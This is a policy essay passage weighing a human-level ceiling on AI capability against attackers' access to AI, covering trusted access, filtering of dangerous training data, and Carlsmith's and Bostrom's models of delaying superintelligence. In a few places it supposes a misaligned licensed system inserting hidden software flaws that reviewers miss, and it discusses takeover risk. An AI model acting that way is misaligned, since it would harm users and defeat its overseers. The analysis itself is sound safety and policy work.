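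Even a software repair can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. A flaw that only a superhuman system could find does no harm while everyone obeys the ceiling. But once the licensed system repairs it, human-level attackers can study the repair and may be able to attack every machine that hasn't installed it. If the program runs on a million machines and a tenth of the owners never update, the repair exposes 100,000 machines to existing human-level attackers while protecting 900,000 from a superhuman attacker that may not exist. The licensed system could avoid this by checking new programs before anyone is running them.

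The licensed system would also be a target for theft. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try to steal the parameters of the most capable models. A thief who succeeded would have the world's only superhuman attacker, and most defenders would have nothing comparable, whereas stealing a human-level model provides only what other attackers will eventually have anyway. If the chance of theft is 2 percent a year, the invented rate used earlier, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is about 18 percent.

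A more basic objection is that a license controls what the owners do with the system but not the system's goals. The ceiling exists because nobody can yet tell whether a general superhuman system is misaligned. If this one is misaligned, repairing the world's software would give it an ideal opportunity to insert hidden flaws, and human-level reviewers might miss them. Aguirre finds it hard to see how systems more powerful than today's would help people manage the risks of AI tools, unless people put them in charge and hoped for the best.

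Staff could reduce this danger by accepting only results that a simple program can check. If the system has to deliver a complete mathematical proof with each repair, its honesty matters much less. That would work for parts of software security but not for vaccines, since only trials can show whether a vaccine is safe.

Other governments would object too. Rodriguez and Cox explain that Plan A has no single global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others verify what they do. Foreign inspectors could confirm that a licensed system exists and how many chips it uses, but they would find it much harder to confirm that it works only on defense. Each government would have good reason to demand its own license, and once several had one, the human-level ceiling would have little effect.

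A license makes more sense as an emergency measure. If inspectors discovered a secret project above the ceiling and could not shut it down, the lawful side would need stronger AI quickly. Governments could agree beforehand on what evidence would justify a license, and prepare the data center, security and tests without training anything. This preparation would help defenders catch up sooner, but it would also let a government break the agreement faster.

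### Giving defenders human-level AI first

Trusted access gives vetted defenders a capability earlier than the public or with fewer restrictions. It requires no exemption, because defenders get nothing above the human-level ceiling. OpenAI has set up several programs of this kind for biology. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological and medical research. In May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which offers the model to trusted developers of tools against pandemics. A separate route for governments adds data protection and expert review of the model's scientific output.

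Public-health agencies, national laboratories, universities, companies and nonprofits can all qualify for access if they have the necessary expertise and internal controls. OpenAI monitors use where it sees fit and can narrow or withdraw access. For early-warning work, the approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm. OpenAI promises to measure the programs' results, but its June plan reports none. Its cybersecurity trusted-access program and a related one called Daybreak are meant to give vetted defenders fewer restrictions than ordinary users.

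A criminal who gets hold of a defender's account can do less damage than one who steals the model, because the company may notice the misuse and close the account. But a useful program needs many accounts. If a thousand organizations each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63 percent. So a company probably can't make its program both very safe and very widely useful.

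Early access also requires a trustworthy model. If the first human-level system turned out to be misaligned, early access would have put it in power companies, disease laboratories and government networks before anywhere else. An alignment audit should come before defenders get access, even though it shortens their head start.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in the best models and its becoming widely available. In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner was responding to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She thinks this is impossible because of the access effect, in which a high-end gaming chip can often do within a couple of years what once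 took a world-class data center.

Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough soil. Actual nuclear controls have been easier. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they could rely on enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, though they still took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

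Many of the preparations she suggests don't involve AI. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery after a large cyberattack, tighten the screening of DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not a specialist in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar argument, treating adaptation as a complement to limits on AI's capabilities. It also describes resilience as the capacity to adapt, which would help against threats that nobody has foreseen.

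### How long the buffer must last

Toner proposes two ways of lengthening a buffer. Companies can delay the release of open models, and researchers can forecast a dangerous ability before any model has it. If the forecast comes w months before the leaders reach the ability, and attackers get it l months after them, defenders have w + l months in all. A protection that takes T months to put in place then leaves people exposed for

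T − (w + l)

months, or not at all if the result is negative. Suppose the warning and the lag are six months each. A software repair that takes a few weeks is ready in plenty of time. A screening law that takes 18 months to pass and enforce leaves six months of exposure. Refitting every commercial building in the United States, at the assumed rate of half a million a year, leaves about eleven years.

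So the lag alone, which recent estimates put at four to seven months for cyber skills, is far too short for the slow physical protections that matter most in biology. A ceiling could greatly increase the warning, however, because the rule itself would announce the highest level of ability that a law-abiding developer will reach. Plan A's halt comes in the mid-2030s. Governments that began in 2026 would have most of a decade to prepare for attackers with human-level AI. (This is an inference. Toner does not discuss ceilings.)

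Defenders have little warning time left in some fields, because AI can match experts in virology or hacking years before it matches experts in everything. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

Exclusive access to an AI that finds flaws loses its value when the buffer ends, so governments should use the buffer to build protections that last, such as stockpiles of respirators. They should postpone any work that AI can do equally well once everyone has it.

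Regulators could also tie the end of the buffer to progress instead of a date. For example, they might allow the next rise in the ceiling only after every large DNA company screens its orders. This would protect people if defenders were slow to start, but it would give anyone who opposed the rise a reason to delay the screening. It would also do nothing about attackers who steal a model or train one in secret.

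Toner warns that even a well-used buffer may fall short if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once. A plateau addresses that worry better than anything else in her essay, because the threats stop multiplying and defenders can work through them one at a time. She also limits her argument to human misuse. She is much less hopeful about using this approach against an AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

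### Whether restrictions slow defenders more than attackers

In the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo argues that restricting models that are good at hacking hurts security teams far more than it hinders attackers. Baloo is the chief operating officer and head of security at Aisle, which sells AI security, so she has a commercial interest in the question. Defenders are short of time, staff and tools, and they have to get each purchase approved, while attackers rarely have such constraints. The ability that helps an attacker write an exploit also helps a defender judge how serious a flaw is and work out how to repair it.

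She compares the restrictions to the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. Some evidence supports this. The rules led companies to build deliberately weak encryption into products for export, and many servers still supported it two decades later. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force connections to use it, in an attack called FREAK. The comparison is imperfect, though, because encryption mostly protects its user, while a model that writes exploits is directly useful for attacks.

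The burden would fall hardest on small companies and public bodies because, Baloo says, they cannot hire people to make up for a missing tool the way large companies can. Some software that everyone depends on comes from very small teams, so restricting those teams could weaken products used by millions. Giving early access to the people who maintain widely used software would help with part of this problem and also protect customers who never apply for access themselves.

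Baloo also gives the strongest argument against her own view. Restrictions slow the spread of a capability, raise its cost and reduce the number of people who can quickly turn a new technique into a weapon, even though they do not stop the most determined attackers. They delay people who could not attack without the model's help, while skilled state hackers lose little.

The value of this delay depends on how much damage a less skilled attacker can do. In cybersecurity, most such attackers want money, and the recent attacks in Britain with open or illegally resold models suggest that restrictions on leading models do not stop them. Millions of organizations also need defensive help, so Baloo's objection is strong there. In biology, one unskilled person with expert guidance might conceivably start a pandemic, and fewer people need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens for their work. Strict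 vetting is therefore easier to justify for virology than for software.

Baloo recommends that security chiefs assume attackers have capable models, and plan for parity instead of exclusive access. She expects defenders to gain more from AI in the end, although attackers have the momentum now. She thinks that within five years raw intelligence from AI models will be a commodity and the fastest side will win, not necessarily the smartest. A human-level ceiling would at least make intelligence more likely to become a commodity.

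### Removing dangerous knowledge from public versions

Companies could avoid some of this conflict by giving the public a model that lacks only the most dangerous knowledge and giving vetted defenders the complete one. In July 2026, Anthropic and AE Studio, a software and research company, presented GRAM, a method with this aim. Earlier experiments show how removing such knowledge can work and where it is likely to fail.

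The simplest approach is to delete dangerous texts from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out texts on dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. This worked far less well than it did on models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training.

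That resistance is less impressive when measured in computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the attempt required about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One H100 at half its top speed could do that in seven hours. A determined group could easily obtain a hundred times as much computation, though it might struggle to find enough suitable text.

Filtering also requires someone to label the dangerous texts, and they will miss some. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method that is less affected by such mistakes. They reserved some of a model's parameters for the unwanted subject, let texts labeled with that subject change only those parameters during training, and then set those parameters to zero. In a small model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, this separated biology from other knowledge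 better than filtering did when some labels were wrong. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

A developer could presumably keep the reserved parameters for vetted users instead of discarding them. The developer would then train one model and release two versions, which would be much cheaper than training each separately. But anyone who stole the complete version would get everything the public version lacked.

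Removing dangerous knowledge from public models works better for some subjects than others. A model can help with homework, contracts and most medical questions without knowing how to handle a dangerous virus. In software, though, a programmer who can't recognize security flaws will write more of them. Removing that knowledge would make new code less secure and harm the small defenders Baloo wants to protect.

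The hardest problem is that a capable model can learn material that was left out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which were small, could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the text they were given, as it might after an internet search. A human-level AI matches top experts, who can teach themselves a neighboring field from its published papers. If an attacker's AI can do the same in an afternoon, removing published knowledge from its training data will delay the attacker only slightly. Withholding unpublished details, such as practical tricks that laboratories have never written up, would delay the attacker longer, provided that those details were never in the training data.

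## How risk adds up over a long plateau

Trusted access and filtered models delay attackers, but a ten-year plateau would probably outlast the delay. After that, attackers with human-level AI would get another chance each year. A ceiling on AI capability can still be worth having even if it weakens defense, because it also postpones the danger from superintelligence. Its risks have to be compared with those of a world without a ceiling.

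### When another year of delay pays

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, weighs two effects of delaying superintelligence. Delay gives researchers time to lower misalignment risk, the chance that superintelligence kills or disempowers humanity once somebody builds it. It also exposes people for longer to background risk, the dangers that safe superintelligence might have reduced, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. By his test, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers misalignment risk by more than the background risk people face in that year.

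Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent annual risk of existential catastrophe (a disaster that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) from causes other than AI. That is about 10 percent a century, rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 percent. He puts an individual's annual risk of death at 0.75 percent, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence ended both risks completely, delaying it would be worthwhile as long as misalignment risk fell by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks a reduction of that size is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

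To illustrate the test, suppose misalignment risk starts at 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of delay removes two percentage points, twenty times the background risk of 0.1 percent. Later years remove less, but each one still lowers total risk through year 29. If weaker defense raised the background risk to 0.5 percent, delay would lower total risk for only 14 years, and at 1 percent for only seven. An advantage for attackers therefore shortens the best plateau well before it is large enough to make any plateau pointless.

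By this test, a pause can also last too long. In the example with a background risk of 0.5 percent, further delay stops being worthwhile while misalignment risk is still 4.6 percent. Carlsmith criticizes people who would pause AI over a misalignment risk of 1 percent or less, or demand something like a formal proof of safety before resuming. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier model of the same tradeoff, found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

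### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, generally favors shorter delays because he counts only the interests of people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for a heart disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone would then still slightly raise the average remaining life, from 40 years to about 42 (3 percent of 1,400).

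Bostrom then lets research make AI safer over time. In his simplest model of timing, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which research lowers that risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ is the death rate after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Some of his results are below.

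| Yearly cut in AI risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent a year (one divided by 40), which Carlsmith considers too high. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Carlsmith's rate of 0.75 percent gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The lower rate seems better here, because the formula applies the death rate, m₀, only to the years of waiting, and most people now alive will die later than that. Their death rate rises as they age, so the true answer is somewhat under 11 years. The change matters less in Bostrom's fuller models. If life after a successful launch is twice as good and people discount the future by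 3 percent a year, the lower rate moves the best delay from zero to about 2.4 years.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a very capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is ready now and carries an 80 percent risk, and the best pause is 6.3 years. The best pause falls to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles during the pause, and rises to 18 years if medicine cuts the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch.

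He gives the spread of bioweapons as one reason the world might become more dangerous at that stage. He also says a pause could backfire by prolonging people's exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have reduced, which is close to the objection that a ceiling favors attackers. But doubling an annual death rate of 2.5 percent means about 200 million more deaths every year. An attack that killed ten million people once a decade would add only about 0.01 percentage points to that rate. In a calculation based on death rates, even terrible attacks hardly shorten the best pause unless they could kill a large share of humanity.

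Carlsmith's main reply is that leaving out future generations would be a "morally glaring omission". If humanity's whole future is at stake, the relevant background risk is closer to 0.1 percent than to 0.75 percent, and longer delays are worthwhile. In his paper, Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and notes his 2003 argument that even very long delays could be best for them if the delays reduced existential risk. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

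### How defense changes the yearly risk

A constant background risk describes a plateau poorly, because attackers gain access and defenders install protections over time. This table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe under four assumptions. The figures are invented and don't come from Carlsmith or Bostrom.

| Background risk | Over ten years | In the tenth year alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 1.0% | 0.10% |
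| 0.5% every year | 4.9% | 0.50% |
| 0.5%, falling by 30% a year | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.1%, rising by 30% a year | 4.2% | 1.06% |

If defenders steadily add air filters, respirator stockpiles and automatic software updates, the risk might follow the third row. About two-thirds of the ten-year total would come in the first three years. Extending the plateau to twenty years would add less than 0.05 percentage points to that total, whereas a constant risk of 0.5 percent a year would reach 9.5 percent over twenty years. Preparing before the plateau would help most. If defenders did the first three years' work by then, the ten-year total would fall to about 0.6 percent.

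In the fourth row, the yearly risk starts at a fifth of the second row's but adds up to nearly as much, because defenders fall further behind each year. So whether the yearly risk rises or falls can matter more than where it starts. The fourth row's tenth year fails Carlsmith's test in the earlier example, because it cuts misalignment risk by about 0.8 percentage points but adds 1.06 points of other risk.

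Short delays add little risk in any of these cases. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt 2025) sorts plans by how much time they would provide for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, action by the US government one to three years, and a leading company using up its lead two to nine months. At a constant risk of 0.5 percent a year, a three-year delay adds about 1.5 percent and a nine-month delay adds less than 0.4 percent. The offense-defense balance is therefore mainly a problem for the most ambitious plans, those that aim for a delay of around ten years.

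### The world without a ceiling

Carlsmith's test assumes, for simplicity, that safe superintelligence would end background risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a similar argument as an objection to its own view. The objection is that people only need to prepare for alignment now, because they can use aligned superintelligence to solve their other problems. This may be right about dangers that only superintelligence creates, but it doesn't apply to a pathogen that someone designs with human-level AI before superintelligence exists.

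Some danger would also remain afterward. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the years after safe superintelligence were still dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which aligned and misaligned AI both threaten catastrophe. Aligned AI can be dangerous because a system that faithfully does what its users want is useful to users who want to cause harm.

The cost of another year under the ceiling is therefore the difference between the yearly risk with the ceiling and the yearly risk after a successful launch. If attackers cause a risk of 0.5 percent a year with human-level AI and 0.3 percent once both sides have superhuman AI, a year of delay needs to cut misalignment risk by only 0.2 percentage points. If superhuman attackers would raise the risk to 0.8 percent, the delay pays even if alignment research makes no progress. (These numbers are invented, and nobody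 has good estimates of either risk.)

Defenders would also have to get the superhuman tools before anyone hostile did. Ordinary attackers would get them later, but a misaligned system would have the same abilities from the start, perhaps before any defender realized there was a threat. If the risk of misalignment is 20 percent, that is also the chance that defenders would face a superhuman opponent instead of gaining a superhuman ally.

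The next table combines these pieces for the earlier example, in which misalignment risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The table assumes that a successful launch ends all background risk, which is the best case for the world without a ceiling.

| Policy | Background risk during the wait | Misalignment risk at launch | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | None | 20% | 20% |
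| Ten-year ceiling, constant 0.5% a year | 4.9% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Ten-year ceiling, 0.5% falling by 30% a year | 1.6% | 7.0% | 8.5% |

The ceiling would come out worse in this comparison only if background risk averaged more than about 1.5 percent a year, fifteen times Carlsmith's figure. This is limited support for a ceiling, because the result depends heavily on the assumed progress in alignment. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. He calls that "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but considers every alternative worse.

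### What would reverse the result

If research cut misalignment risk by only 1 percent of its value each year, the risk would be about 18 percent after ten years. Adding a constant background risk of 0.5 percent a year would bring the total to 22 percent, which is higher than with no ceiling. If defenders lowered the background risk by 30 percent a year, the total would be about 19 percent, only slightly lower than with no ceiling. A ceiling would also be a poor choice if alignment turned out to be easy, since there would be little risk to remove.

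Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. According to 80,000 Hours, before Plan A's AI workforce takes on alignment research, adversarial teams would test the controls on it and developers would train the AIs to be honest and cooperative, though they couldn't guarantee this behavior in every situation. The workforce would then try to build systems that people can understand more reliably, or even prove safe. If Bostrom is right that the easiest gains come early, the first years of a plateau are the most valuable for alignment, but they are also when defenders have the fewest protections in place.

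The speed of deployment could favor either a plateau or progress without a ceiling. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He expects human-range AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy. Without a ceiling, then, many hospitals and companies would still be installing human-level defenses when superhuman attacks became possible, while a plateau would give them time to finish.

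That argument fails if defenders don't use the plateau to improve their defenses, because attackers then get ten years against much the same defenses. It also fails if superhuman AI can speed up physical work enormously. If robots refitted the country's buildings in one year instead of twelve, the world without a ceiling on AI would be better protected sooner. Few of the delays in biology come from a shortage of intelligence, so such a speedup would take a great deal of new machinery as well as better advice.

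A ceiling looks worst if attackers reach it quickly but would otherwise have stayed far behind the leaders. If leaders could keep every superhuman model from being stolen or copied for a decade, a ceiling would deprive defenders of a lasting advantage. But open-weight models are only months behind on cyber skills, so leaders seem unlikely to manage this unless governments restrict access much more tightly. If attackers would soon have superhuman tools anyway, the ceiling denies them those tools, and defenders give up only a fairly short lead.

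A ceiling might also collapse before it has served its purpose. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* expects a complete pause to fall apart within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in a worse political climate. If the chance of collapse were 5 percent each year, a figure made up for illustration, a ceiling would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. Carlsmith doubts that pauses could last for decades, mostly because governments would struggle to verify that nobody was secretly improving algorithms. But masks, filters and repaired software would still protect people after a collapse, as would whatever researchers had learned about alignment. Governments therefore have even more reason to install protections early if they doubt the ceiling will last.

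### Pausing earlier or later

A lower ceiling would leave attackers with weaker AI. Carlsmith warns that biological risk may rise significantly as AI makes the relevant skills available to more people, and that defenses may not improve fast enough to compensate. He calls this an argument for pausing earlier, if governments pause at all. His biggest doubt about a multi-year pause, even in an ideally coordinated world, is that other existential risks might by then be much higher than they are today. He still guesses that the early gains in alignment would outweigh those risks.

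The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on a January workshop on AI and biology, distinguishes two dangers. Language models can spread biological knowledge to more people, and specialized design tools may let sophisticated groups do things they could not do before. A human-level ceiling limits the second danger if it covers the specialized tools. Only an earlier pause would limit the first, because by the time AI matches top experts, it has already made much of their knowledge available to everyone who can use it.

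In virology, a pause may come late, since leading models already outscore experts on written tests and nobody can recall a released model. A pause now could still keep future systems from improving an attacker's planning and troubleshooting, but it could not restore the barriers that existed before today's models.

An earlier pause would probably slow alignment research too, because researchers would have weaker AI to help them. In the running example, suppose a lower ceiling held background risk at 0.1 percent a year but research then cut misalignment risk by only 2 percent of its value each year. After ten years the total chance of catastrophe would be about 17 percent, compared with 11.5 percent under the human-level ceiling. The lower ceiling would be the better choice if human-level AI raised background risk above about 1.2 percent a year. Bostrom also objects that if a pause comes too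 early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would do more good.

A ceiling somewhat above human level would have the opposite effects. Defenders could judge unknown genetic sequences better, and researchers would have more capable assistants, but attackers would eventually get stronger tools too. Human experts would also be less able to check the AI inspectors' work, which would raise the misalignment risk from the systems already in use.

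Governments might be able to set different limits for different fields. They could hold AI below expert level in the most dangerous parts of virology and let it reach expert level in mathematics, programming and alignment research. This would preserve the faster alignment progress and remove some of the biological risk, but vetted biologists would need access to the more capable systems. The limits would also be hard to enforce, because general models can learn biology on their own and inspectors can miss small biological models.
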